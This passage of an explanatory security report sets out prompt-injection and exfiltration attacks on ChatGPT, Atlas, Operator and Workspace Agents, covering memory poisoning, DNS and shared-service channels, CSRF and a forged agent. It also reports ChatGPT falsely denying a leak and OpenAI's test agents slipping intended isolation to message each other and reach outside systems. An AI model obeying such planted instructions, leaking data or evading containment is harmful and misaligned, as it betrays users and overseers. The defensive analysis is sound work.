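According to Radware, two OpenAI restrictions stood in the way. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat, so a malicious email read through Gmail could not make it save anything to memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory, so planting a link there would not work.

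The first restriction worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still consult its memory at the start of a chat and then use a connector. It could also follow instructions in a file the user had shared to change its memory, because reading such a file did not involve a connector.

The researchers combined these two openings. The victim shared a file containing the attacker's instructions, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it to memory: to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message, and to save any sensitive information the user shared. The web addresses were in the email, so the rule in memory did not need to contain any. In later chats, ChatGPT read its memory, opened the email through Gmail and leaked the data before answering the user.

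OpenAI restricted writing to memory after using a connector and, separately, opening links from memory. These restrictions did not prevent a stored instruction from sending ChatGPT to a mailbox that contained further instructions. A stronger separation would have to track where an instruction came from, even after ChatGPT had saved it and started a new conversation. Otherwise, ChatGPT can treat a sentence from a stranger's file as one of the user's own preferences.

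Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* had already described how an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through web browsing, for example from a comment on a news site or blog. ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, but as in Radware's attack, the separation did not keep the attacker's instructions out of memory.

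Radware also altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful and misleading medical advice. This persistent attack did not require ChatGPT to send data anywhere, so a rule about web addresses offers no protection against it.

Some summaries of ZombieAgent made the persistent attack sound easier to start than it was. Radware said in its announcement that a single malicious email could become the entry point to a growing campaign, shortly after describing rules implanted in long-term memory. In the technical account, the memory attack starts when the victim shares a file with ChatGPT, because the restriction on connectors prevented an email from changing memory directly. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* described theft without user interaction, but it also described the persistent version as starting with a shared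 file. The one-time theft was zero-click, but the persistent attack required the victim to accept a file from the attacker and upload it. After one upload, the rules would stay in force until someone removed them or OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled them.

### Spreading from one inbox to another

Radware also described a malicious email with instructions for ChatGPT to collect email addresses from recent messages and send them to the attacker's server. The server would then automatically email the same instructions to each address. If a recipient also used ChatGPT with their mail, the process could repeat.

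Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), a shorter advisory for businesses, compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to the advisory, a compromised agent can itself forward the malicious message. In the technical account, however, ChatGPT only supplies the addresses, and the attacker's server sends the emails. Many older email worms were convincing because their messages came from a colleague's real account. These emails would not, but they don't have to convince the recipient because they are written for ChatGPT.

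Each new theft would work only if the recipient had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT and then asked ChatGPT to use it. Radware reports no test in which the attack spread from inbox to inbox, so its speed and reach are unknown. An attacker could also buy a list of email addresses, but the victim's inbox offers better targets because it shows who corresponds with the victim.

In the announcement, Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president for threat intelligence, said that attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot that agents create. Radware gave no example, and the announcement's legal notice lists this remark among its forward-looking statements, which concern future events.

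### The repair after ZombieAgent

Radware says OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025 but does not describe the fix. Six weeks later, OpenAI published its rule that ChatGPT may automatically open only addresses already recorded by an independent web crawler. The rule would block new addresses on an attacker's server even if ChatGPT had not altered them. OpenAI did not mention ZombieAgent when it published the rule, which may have been the December fix, part of it or a separate measure.

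The small leak through pages the crawler has already found, which Rehberger describes on Embrace The Red, is in effect a slower version of ZombieAgent. The attacker now has to prepare public pages in advance and wait for the crawler to find them, or already own a large website.

OpenAI's posts on link safety do not cover the other half of ZombieAgent, the instructions in memory. They do not state whether ChatGPT can still use a connector after reading its memory, or whether a file can still change that memory. A check on web addresses can stop a stored instruction from sending data out, but the instruction may remain in memory and affect ChatGPT's answers.

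## Leaks through the environment where ChatGPT runs code

OpenAI's checks on web addresses apply when ChatGPT displays an image or opens a page. ChatGPT can also write programs and run them in an environment on OpenAI's computers, and a program can communicate in other ways. In 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point published two attacks that leaked private data through this environment. One sent the data to a server on the internet, and the other to a different ChatGPT account.

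### What the container is for

If a user uploads a table of sales figures and asks for a chart, ChatGPT writes a Python program, runs it and puts the result in its answer. The program runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and software. OpenAI cannot review every program before it runs, and a stranger's text may have influenced what the model wrote. The container limits the harm a bad program can do. In principle, the program cannot reach another customer's files or send data to the outside world.

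Programs often need something from outside the container, though, such as the address of another computer or a software library to download. OpenAI gave containers access to shared services for these jobs. A program inside the container decides what text its requests to these services contain. If a service forwards that text, or stores it where someone else can read it, data can leave the container without an internet connection.

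### Data hidden in domain name lookups

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the earlier attack. The researchers found that the container could still make domain name system (DNS) lookups. OpenAI had said that the container could not make direct outbound network requests, and an ordinary internet connection failed when the researchers tried one.

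DNS translates a domain name into the numerical address of a computer. If a DNS server has no stored answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can log every name in these queries. The researchers encoded data as part of a name under their own domain and had the container look it up. The data reached them even though the container never connected to their server.

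A domain name can be only about 250 characters long, so this is a slow way to copy a large file. But the attacker could tell ChatGPT to pick out the valuable part first, such as the user's own words, text from an uploaded file, or the conclusions ChatGPT had drawn from them. A summary of a contract, for example, needs far fewer lookups than the full text and may be worth more to the attacker.

In one demonstration, the researchers built a personal doctor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone sets up with their own instructions and files for other people to use. A user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of lab results that included the patient's name, and asked for help. While the GPT gave the user a medical assessment, the researchers' server received the assessment and the patient's identity.

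OpenAI does not give the builder of a custom GPT access to users' conversations. A builder can link the GPT to an outside service through the Actions feature, but ChatGPT then shows the user where the data will go and asks for approval. No such request appeared in the demonstration. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT confidently replied that it had not.

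Check Point Research says this happened because ChatGPT treated the container as unable to send data out, and so did not handle the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's permission. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation, but ChatGPT's false answer fits it. The false answer also means that asking ChatGPT whether it has leaked anything tells a user little.

The attack also worked without a custom GPT if the victim pasted the attacker's prompt into an ordinary chat. Every later message in that chat could then leak. Many websites offer ready-made prompts for better results at work, and people routinely copy them. The researchers suggested that an attacker could also advertise a prompt as a way to unlock paid features, so that the reader would expect it to contain strange text.

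The researchers also used DNS replies to send commands into the container. This gave them a remote shell, which let them run commands in the container from another computer and read the results. The commands did not pass through the model, so its training and safety checks had no effect on them, and the results did not appear in the chat.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use, though victims would have had little chance of noticing any. A search of OpenAI's lookup records, if the company kept them, would be better evidence.

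### A package service that accounts shared

The February repair did not isolate the containers from each other. Check Point found a second hidden channel in June 2026, according to the Russian news report *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (CNews, 2026). Check Point Research's *AI Research* page credits the work to Alexey Bukhteyev and dates his report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, to 8 September 2026.

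This channel ran through the service that supplied software libraries. Programmers normally download these from public sites. To avoid giving containers internet access, OpenAI ran its own copy of JFrog Artifactory, a commercial product that stores library packages for a company's internal use. Containers belonging to different customers could not contact each other, but they could all contact this service.

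The Italian site IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* traces the problem to the credentials OpenAI had placed in a container. The container only needed permission to download packages from Artifactory, but the credentials also allowed a program to change some of the labels attached to stored files. Each label has a name and a value, and can be used, for example, to record a package's status. The researchers did not have to steal a password or gain extra privileges.

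Check Point tested the channel with two accounts. One account wrote a value into a label on a file in Artifactory, and the other read it from the same file. Check Point compared the service to a clipboard that the isolated containers shared. An account could also leave a message there and collect the reply later.

Writing a label looks less suspicious than connecting to an unknown server because the text stays on OpenAI's own network, inside a service that containers are supposed to use. A filter that checked for private data being sent to the internet would have had nothing to inspect. The attacker could then retrieve the data from a container in their own ChatGPT account.

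### The hidden task in the victim's chat

To access another person's mail, the attacker needed that person's ChatGPT to look for messages in the shared labels and act on them. CNews reports that this could happen if the victim pasted in a malicious prompt, used a custom GPT with hidden instructions, or sent a message in a shared conversation that the attacker had prepared.

Suppose Anna opens a shared conversation about holiday planning and asks about train times. ChatGPT answers her question, and that answer is all she sees. During the same turn, it also follows the attacker's earlier instruction to fetch a task from a label in Artifactory. The task is to read her email, so ChatGPT reads the messages through the Gmail connector and writes what it finds into another label, where the attacker's container collects it.

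In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT likewise read Gmail data and passed it to another account while answering an ordinary request. The container had no access to the mailbox, but the model could use both the connector and the container in one conversation, so it could move data between them. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point called this a "coerced insider" flaw. The attacker does not need to break into the mailbox, only to manipulate an agent that already has access to the data.

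Fetching the task from a label also let the attacker change the task, perhaps after seeing the first results, without changing the instruction in the shared conversation. ZombieAgent's stored rule, which pointed to an email, had worked in a similar way.

One sign of the theft was visible to the user, a small "Talked to Gmail" label beside the answer. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out that the label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim could not use it to stop the attack. Anna might wonder why a question about trains involved her mailbox, but the label would have looked normal if she had asked about a booking confirmation.

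The demonstration targeted Gmail. The Finnish news site ETN says the attack might also have reached Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub. The attacker could also try to get the conversation history and files in the container. Their access depended on which services the victim had connected and on the permissions and controls that applied.

IlSoftware.it notes that an attacker could not pick a Gmail account at random and read its mail through ChatGPT, contrary to what some headlines suggested. The victim first had to bring the attacker's instructions into a chat, so the attack was harder to start than ShadowLeak, which needed only an email in the inbox and a suitable request from the user.

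OpenAI confirmed that it had stopped using the Artifactory service. CNews reports that the channel between accounts had already stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. If containers still download packages, the replacement service needs to keep accounts separate, which the Artifactory service failed to do.

### Two faults with different repairs

Both thefts combined a planted instruction with a weakness in the container. The instruction made ChatGPT gather the data and hand it to a program, which used the weakness to pass the data to someone else. The thefts would have failed if ChatGPT had ignored the instruction or if the container had been fixed, but those are quite different repairs.

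The DNS attack showed that a container could send data out even when it could not open an internet connection. By September, Check Point had shown that blocking connections between two containers did not keep their data apart either, since both could write to the same service. In each case, OpenAI had blocked the direct path but left an indirect one through a service that the container needed for its work.

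Training a model to resist malicious instructions does not change how these services work. A DNS server forwards a name regardless of how the model interprets it, and Artifactory accepted changes to labels from any program with suitable credentials. The test with two accounts shows this especially clearly, because it involved no victim and nobody had to trick ChatGPT. The remote shell also shows it, since the researchers' commands ran in the container without passing through the model.

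Better training could still have helped the victims. If the model had refused to search Anna's mailbox during a conversation about trains, it would have had no email to leak. OpenAI could also train the model to treat a lookup as something that can carry data, which might correct the mistake in the doctor demonstration. But training only makes a refusal more likely. These attacks also placed instructions where legitimate ones normally appear, such as in a user's own message or the setup of a custom GPT, so the model had less reason to reject them than a command in a stranger's email.

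An isolation flaw can be fixed more reliably than a model's susceptibility to malicious prompts. If a container's credentials are read-only, Artifactory will reject every attempt to change a label, regardless of the attacker's prompt. OpenAI could also give each account a separate service, or answer lookups only for names on an approved list. Security engineers used such measures long before language models existed. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, also removes routes by restricting features through which data could leave.

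OpenAI has also had trouble with the same kind of service without an outsider planting instructions. In August 2026 it described an incident in which its experimental agents, during internal security tests, found ways to write files to Artifactory and used it to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had intended to restrict communication between them. The agents later got Artifactory to make internet requests for them, and their activity reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

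medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports Check Point's claim that both cases originated in the same shared internal service, and that its researchers had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach. IlSoftware.it treats the cases as more distinct, because the agents also exploited other vulnerabilities and worked in a research environment, whereas Check Point crossed the boundary between ChatGPT accounts. On either account, training the agents to ignore strangers' instructions would not have closed the channel they used.

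Removing Artifactory closed only one route, and Mynavi News notes that the idea of misusing an agent's permissions still applies after the fix. CNews advises users to disconnect apps they do not need and, where ChatGPT offers it, to choose "Always ask" for the rest. If ChatGPT had asked for approval before opening Gmail, Anna could have refused, whereas the "Talked to Gmail" label appeared too late for her to do so.

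## Attacker text accepted as the user's own input

OpenAI trains its models to obey a user's request and to ignore commands in a web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the sources of instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by those of developers who build on its models, and then the user's requests. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, has no authority by default, and neither does text that the user quotes. ChatGPT can use such text as information, but it should follow instructions in it only if a source with authority has told it to.

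This ranking depends on each message's role, such as "user" or "tool", which the software around the model assigns. If that software puts an attacker's sentence into a message with the role "user", the sentence ranks as high as one Anna typed. The "user" role doesn't guarantee that the user wrote the message, since OpenAI also defines it as a catch-all for data it wants to give the model.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes exercises that train a model to respect the ranking of roles by trust. Each exercise contains an instruction from a trusted role and a conflicting one from a less trusted role, and a short program checks whether the model followed the trusted one. The model learns to act on the role labels but not to check whether they are correct. The training therefore helps when a malicious sentence arrives as part of a web page, but much less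 when the software has already labelled the sentence as the user's request.

Software can usually establish that a request came from a user's account, and sometimes that the user pressed a key to send it, but neither shows that the user wrote or even read the text. Outside researchers have exploited this through Atlas's address bar, ChatGPT's memory and the tool for building Workspace Agents.

### A malformed address in Atlas

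The address bar in Atlas, also called the omnibox, accepted both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. When the user pressed Enter, Atlas had to decide which it had received. SecurityWeek pointed out that Chrome makes a similar decision between addresses and search terms. A wrong guess in Chrome does little harm, because the browser just searches the web for the mistyped address. In Atlas, the text could go to an agent able to click and type in the user's accounts.

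On 24 October 2025, three days after Atlas launched, Martí Jordà, an engineer at the security company NeuralTrust, showed how an attacker could get text accepted as the user's own input. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes a line of text that resembles a web address but also contains instructions in ordinary language. A deliberate formatting error makes the address invalid, so Atlas passed the whole line to ChatGPT as a request from the user. In the demonstration, the agent followed the instructions and opened NeuralTrust's website.

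SecurityWeek's report suggested at one point that Atlas accepted the disguised text as an address and therefore restricted it less. In Jordà's account, Atlas trusted the text as the user's request because it failed the address check. Making that check stricter would, by itself, send more text to ChatGPT. Jordà recommends a strict check, but he also wants the browser to refuse ambiguous text instead of automatically treating it as a request.

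Futurism noted that, unlike indirect prompt injection, this attack requires the user to copy the false address and paste it into the bar. Jordà says a click could also deliver it. He suggests that an attacker could put the text behind a "Copy link" button, since few people read a long address before pasting it.

A clipboard attack could remove the need for the user to copy the attacker's text deliberately. Fortune (2025) reported that one Atlas user had demonstrated a web page with hidden copy commands in its buttons. If the agent clicked a button, it could unknowingly overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link. The user might later paste that link, expecting something else. The report describes ordinary malicious links and does not show that anyone combined this method with NeuralTrust's malformed addresses. A combined attack would still require the user to paste the text into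 the address bar.

Jordà gives two examples of more harmful uses but reports no test of either. An attacker could send the victim to a copy of a Google page that collects passwords, or tell the agent to delete the victim's spreadsheets from Google Drive. He also says that requests from the address bar may face fewer safety checks than text from a web page. This fits OpenAI's ranking, but he did not compare the same instruction in both places. Atlas's visit to a harmless website shows that it misclassified the text, but not that the agent would have deleted files without asking the user first.

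This attack could do wider damage than an ordinary malicious page. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading the user's pages on another. Jordà points out that the policy does not restrict an agent acting for the user, because the agent can move between sites as the user can.

Jordà's other suggestions concern the missing information about where the text came from. The browser could make the user choose between visiting an address and asking ChatGPT, and show clearly which one was active. It could also record whether the user typed each part of a request or it came from something that looked like a link. He would also treat every request from the bar as untrusted until the user confirmed any use of tools. That would protect people who paste carelessly, but it would interrupt everyone who had typed a real request.

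NeuralTrust published the flaw the day it found it, so OpenAI had no time to respond beforehand. Jordà mentions no reply or fix in the post.

### Forged requests and ChatGPT's memory

Anna submits the text herself in the address bar attack, whereas in cross-site request forgery (CSRF) her browser submits a request without her knowledge.

When Anna logs in to a website, it gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her session. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so she doesn't have to enter her password every time. If she then opens an attacker's page in another tab, code on that page can tell her browser to send a request to the first website, and the browser may attach her cookie automatically. Unless the website makes further checks, it accepts the cookie and carries out the request as if Anna had made it. Attackers have traditionally used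 this technique, called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), to change an account's email address or make a purchase.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) lists the usual protections. A website can put an unpredictable token in its own pages and reject any request that lacks it. The same-origin policy normally prevents an attacker's page from reading the token. The website can also check which site a request came from, or set its cookies so that browsers do not attach them to requests from other sites.

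In October 2025 the security company LayerX reported that an attacker could use CSRF to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, an attack it called "Tainted Memories". The victim has to be logged in to ChatGPT and click a link to a malicious page. That page makes the victim's browser send a forged request that adds the attacker's instructions to the memory without the victim's knowledge. The instructions take effect the next time the victim makes a request to which they apply.

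LayerX withheld the technical details to prevent others from repeating the attack, so outsiders cannot tell what the forged request did. It may have written to the memory directly, which would bypass any judgment by the model about what to remember, so training could not prevent it. Or it may have submitted a message asking ChatGPT to remember something, in which case the model would have handled the attacker's text before storing it. Tenable had already shown that a link could submit such a message.

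ChatGPT's memory is tied to the account, so an entry added while Anna is at home would also be there when she opens ChatGPT at work. Changing browsers or restarting the computer would not remove it. Radware's ZombieAgent also used memory, but it planted its rules through a shared file.

LayerX gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write a program. The script looks like what the user requested, but ChatGPT has added code that fetches more code from a server the attacker controls. LayerX says the flaw allows remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine. In this example, though, the user still has to download and run the script, and a programmer who reads it first could notice the added code.

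ChatGPT also displayed a warning about the script, but LayerX considered the warning easy to overlook. LayerX concedes that ChatGPT blocks some such attempts, depending on how well the attacker disguises them. This is hard to reconcile with its claim elsewhere that ChatGPT is compelled to carry out stored instructions. LayerX gave no success rate. It reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its account mentions no fix.

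### Why Tainted Memories affected other browsers too

Tainted Memories affected ChatGPT users on any browser, according to LayerX, although SC Media described it as a vulnerability in Atlas. ChatGPT's servers accepted a request that they should have rejected, and that request could come from Chrome or Edge as well as Atlas, so OpenAI could not fix the flaw for everyone by changing Atlas alone, and switching browsers would not protect users.

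LayerX says Atlas users were at greater risk partly because Atlas kept them logged in to ChatGPT by default, so there was usually a valid session for a forged request to use. Someone who used ChatGPT occasionally in another browser might not have been logged in when they opened the malicious page.

The other reason is that Atlas blocked few malicious pages. LayerX tested Atlas against 103 phishing pages and other web attacks that it had found in circulation, and Atlas stopped 6 of them, or 5.8 per cent. In LayerX's testing, Edge had stopped 53 per cent and Chrome 47 per cent. Two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, had stopped 7 per cent, and a third, Dia, had done about as well as Chrome.

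These figures measure how often a browser refuses to open a page it recognises as dangerous. They do not measure how often the agent in Atlas would obey instructions on a page, or how often an attempt to plant a memory would succeed. LayerX's claim that Atlas users were up to 90 per cent more vulnerable also comes from this test. Atlas let through 94 per cent of the pages, so the claim would fit a comparison with a browser that lets through half. Atlas's rate was about 78 per cent higher than Chrome's and twice as high as Edge's.

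Phishing protection helps somewhat against Tainted Memories, because a page that the browser blocks cannot send a forged request. But an attacker could set up a new page that no browser recognises yet, or add the code to a legitimate website. If ChatGPT rejected forged requests, none of these pages could change the memory.

### Links that contain a request

An attacker can also write a request to ChatGPT into a link. ChatGPT let links fill in its message box, much as other websites let a shared link fill in a search form. Tenable reported to OpenAI in April 2025 that ChatGPT also submitted the text as soon as the page opened, without asking the user to confirm.

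One click was therefore enough to start a conversation in the victim's account with a message the attacker had written. In that message, the attacker could tell ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory or to summarise a malicious web page, which would add an indirect prompt injection to the attack. The attacker could also use the link to select the model and turn on web search.

OpenAI had released a fix to all users by 30 April, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July, nearly three months after the first report, OpenAI told Tenable that it had added protection against automatic submission. This protection used information that browsers attach to a request to show whether it came from another site.

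The protection did not prevent a similar flaw in the builder for Workspace Agents, which OpenAI introduced the following April. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain instructions, which the builder submitted as soon as the page loaded. Zenity Labs does not explain why the protection failed. Like OpenAI's check on image addresses, the protection may have covered only some parts of ChatGPT.

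### AgentForger, from the click to the schedule

Zenity Labs named its attack AgentForger. Normally, an employee creates a Workspace Agent by describing it to the builder in conversation. The employee chooses a template, connects tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent and publishes it. Each step gives the employee a chance to notice something wrong. With AgentForger, the attacker's link started the conversation and included instructions for all the remaining steps.

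The attack worked with one click if the victim was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already set up at least one connector. The link led to ChatGPT's real website, so checking the domain would not have revealed the attack. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* shows the email from Zenity Labs' demonstration, which offered the link as a template for a time-saving agent.

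The builder opened in the victim's session and followed the attacker's list of instructions. It created an agent from a "Chief of Staff" template and connected it to Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Teams and the victim's calendars. The victim had authorised these connections earlier, so no new consent screen appeared. The builder then turned off the approval requirement for Outlook and published the agent.

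Next, it ran the agent in preview mode, which used the victim's real accounts and the settings the builder had just applied. The agent could therefore act in Outlook immediately, without asking for approval.

The builder also gave the agent several hourly schedules, offset so that it ran every five minutes. On each run, the agent searched the victim's inbox for new tasks emailed by the attacker, carried them out through the connected services and emailed back the results. It would keep running even if the victim closed the tab and never opened ChatGPT again.

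In a second post, Zenity Labs describes what the agent did with these tasks. The agent combined messages, files and calendar entries into a map of the organisation, including who worked on which projects. It found a document about a possible acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned planned job cuts, and a spreadsheet of employees' pay. It also found a password in Slack and sent it to the attacker. The researchers gave the password search an innocent pretext, as they had in AgentFlayer.

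The agent could read the employee's data and also act as the employee. It sent colleagues a Teams message asking them to confirm their login details on a fake Microsoft page. Zenity Labs also tested an approval request for a transfer of $242,500. Colleagues would have more reason to trust such messages than an outside email, because they came from the employee's own account.

The posts show that each of these tasks could succeed, but they report no failed attempts or success rates. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the company's announcement of 23 July, adds that the internal phishing campaigns compromised further agents. The technical account describes the fake login page but no second agent, so it does not support that claim.

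An attentive employee might have noticed the builder opening in their browser or the attacker's tasks arriving in their inbox, although by then the preview could already have sent data out. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* said that the agent's creation, presence and control would be completely invisible to the organisation under certain conditions. That is plausible for the scheduled runs, which happened in the background.

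### The approval setting and OpenAI's fix

According to OpenAI, Workspace Agents need human approval by default for actions that change something in a connected service, such as sending an email, but the agent's author can alter this requirement. In AgentForger, the attacker's instructions reached the builder as though they came from the author, so the attacker could remove the approval requirement before the agent took its first action.

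According to Zenity Labs, the attack worked because the builder acted on text from a link without confirming it with the user, and let the same text change security settings. If the builder had waited for the employee to press a button, the attack would have needed a second action from the employee. If switching off approvals had required a person to use a separate screen, the forged agent would have had to ask for approval before sending its first email.

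Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that held the instructions. The fix came much faster than the one for the similar flaw Tenable had reported, and it was complete in that links can no longer deliver instructions to the builder.

The removal addresses the first cause. Zenity does not report that OpenAI also stopped the builder from changing approval settings on request. If it did not, an attacker could try to persuade an employee to paste a description of a seemingly useful agent into the builder, much like the pasted prompts in Check Point's attacks. The employee could read the text first, which AgentForger did not allow, but might miss one line about approvals in a long description.

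Removing the parameter would not by itself stop an agent an attacker had already created, because the agent ran on its own schedule. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reported no evidence of abuse before the fix. It did not say whether OpenAI had searched for agents created through such a link.

Employers could limit their exposure somewhat, because OpenAI lets administrators decide who can build and publish agents and which apps and actions are available. A company that let only a few people build agents would have left an attacker with fewer employees to target, though those few might also have had the widest access.

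### Prompt injection or a web flaw

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts indirect prompt injection with the direct kind, in which an attacker enters a deceptive prompt. NeuralTrust's attack fits neither description well, because the text reaches ChatGPT by the direct route but the victim enters it. The attack starts with a parsing error in ordinary software, which classifies a malformed address as a request. In a browser without an agent, that error would have produced a useless web search. The harm comes entirely from the model following instructions in the text, so the attack is still prompt injection.

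Tainted Memories begins with a conventional web flaw, CSRF. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that writing to an assistant's memory through CSRF is not prompt injection by itself, because the model need not process a malicious prompt when the request arrives. The stored text may not even contain an instruction. In their scenario, it is a false account number that ChatGPT repeats weeks later when the user asks where to send a payment. They based this scenario partly on press reports about AI browsers and did not test it on ChatGPT. In LayerX's example, the text stored through CSRF did work as a prompt injection, because it changed the code that ChatGPT wrote.

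AgentForger relies on the conventional flaw more than the other exploits do. Zenity Labs calls it CSRF, and it does make a logged-in user's browser start an action the user did not intend. Unlike in textbook CSRF, the request came from ChatGPT's own page after the victim opened the link. A secret token might not have stopped it, since OpenAI's page could have included the token when it submitted the attacker's text. The builder needed to ask the user before acting on text from a link.

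The forged agent obeyed the attacker's emails because its configuration told it to. The emails resemble indirect prompt injections such as the one in ShadowLeak, but that email diverted Deep Research from its user's task, whereas here the attacker had written the task. Even a model that followed OpenAI's ranking of instructions perfectly could have obeyed the emails, because the ranking lets a higher-ranked instruction give authority to text from a tool.

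*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) uses the term "hybrid threats" for attacks that combine prompt injection with web exploits, and argues that they can evade defences built for only one of the two. With AgentForger, for example, an email filter would have found a link to OpenAI's genuine website, while the model received what looked like a user's request to build an agent.

The choice of model can still affect how much damage a web flaw does. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a mock concert-ticket site whose chatbot could open any web address, including internal ones that outsiders could not reach. They tried five kinds of attack on seven models and found that the models varied substantially in susceptibility, even though the site had the same flaw each time. A more cautious model might have refused to switch off approvals in AgentForger, or to add unexplained code to a LayerX victim's script.

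OpenAI could end Zenity's attack by removing one feature of a link, without relying on such caution. It could protect ChatGPT's memory from forged requests with measures that web developers have used for years. Pasted text is harder to deal with, because even if Atlas had made Anna choose between visiting an address and asking ChatGPT, she could have chosen to ask and then pasted in a stranger's request.

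## Browser agents acting in logged-in accounts: Operator and Atlas

In the attacks on Atlas's address bar and the Workspace Agents builder, ChatGPT received a stranger's text as if the user had sent it. Researchers have also hijacked ChatGPT's browser agents with text that stayed on an ordinary web page. The agents could do harm because they could use any site where the user was logged in and move between sites mid-task. Browsers have restricted websites' access to each other's data since the mid-1990s, but an agent can carry data from one site to another without breaking any of the browser's rules.

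### How browsers keep sites apart

A web page can contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs when it loads the page. Suppose Anna has her email open in one tab and an unfamiliar website in another. Without the browser's same-origin policy, a script on the unfamiliar page could read her email, because her browser is already logged in.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a web address's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number (which identifies a service on that host). The browser labels each script with the origin of the page that runs it, and each page's data with that page's origin. A script can read data only if the two labels match exactly. Two pages on one site have different origins if one uses http and the other https, or if only one of the host names begins with "www".

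The policy covers transfers that software makes automatically, which Anna might never notice. It does not restrict transfers she chooses to make herself, such as copying a phone number from an email and pasting it into a form on another site.

An agent uses web pages much as a person does. OpenAI wrote that the agent in Atlas views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser "just as you would". To read Anna's mail, it opens the mail page and reads what is displayed. No script from another site has requested the data, so the browser has no origins to compare. The agent also keeps a history of its task, which the model receives again at later steps, including those on an attacker's page. If text on that page gets the agent to type in private data it read earlier, that data moves from one origin to another even though no script has violated the same-origin policy.

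A prompt injection on one site can also make an agent act on another. The usual protections against cross-site request forgery (CSRF) do not stop this, because the agent opens the real page, which contains the secret token, and clicks the button there. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes this as the return of CSRF. An agent can do more than a forged request usually can, because it also reads the website's response. But the attack only works if the model follows the injected instructions, which it may not do every time.

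Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that they differed widely in what an agent could do with web content. In the least restrictive browsers, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to make the agent steal content from other sites or forge the user's actions there. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, four of the seven browsers created ways around the same-origin policy.

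The researchers carried out a complete attack on Atlas, in which a website stole information from a second site embedded in it. Web pages often embed others, such as maps or advertisements, and the same-origin policy normally stops the outer page from reading the embedded one. An agent that looks at the whole page can see the contents of both. Kohlbrenner, quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, advised even fairly knowledgeable users not to trust these agents in a browser that contains their credentials.

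### Operator and a private email address

In February 2025, within weeks of Operator's release, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that made the agent take personal details from one site and enter them on another. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how he did it.

Rehberger put his instructions in a GitHub issue, a public post that reports a problem with software. On most projects a stranger can create one, and a developer might well ask an agent to look into it. Acting as that developer, Rehberger pasted the issue's address into Operator and, in some tests, also asked it to investigate.

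The issue linked to a page on another server and presented it as a tool. Operator followed the link, then returned to the issue for the rest of the task. It opened the account settings on Hacker News, a discussion site where the test user was logged in, and copied the user's email address, which was not public. It then entered the address in a text box on Rehberger's page, which sent everything in the box straight to his server.

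Operator could read the Hacker News settings page because the user was logged in, and it then copied the address to Rehberger's page. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on Rehberger's page from reading the settings page. The attack did not rely on a security flaw in Hacker News.

Rehberger reports that the method also worked on The Guardian and Booking.com. On Booking.com, the stolen data included a home address and a phone number. He gives no success rate and warns that neither the attacks nor the defences worked every time. The result also depended on how the user phrased the request.

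### Why the confirmation request came too late

OpenAI designed Operator to ask the user before consequential actions, and in Rehberger's tests it often asked before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing. When he tried to make it change the user's GitHub status message, Operator opened the right page and typed his text, then asked for approval before pressing the button. On his first attempt, the change had gone through without a question, but he could not repeat that. His other attempts to make Operator press "Update" buttons generally failed.

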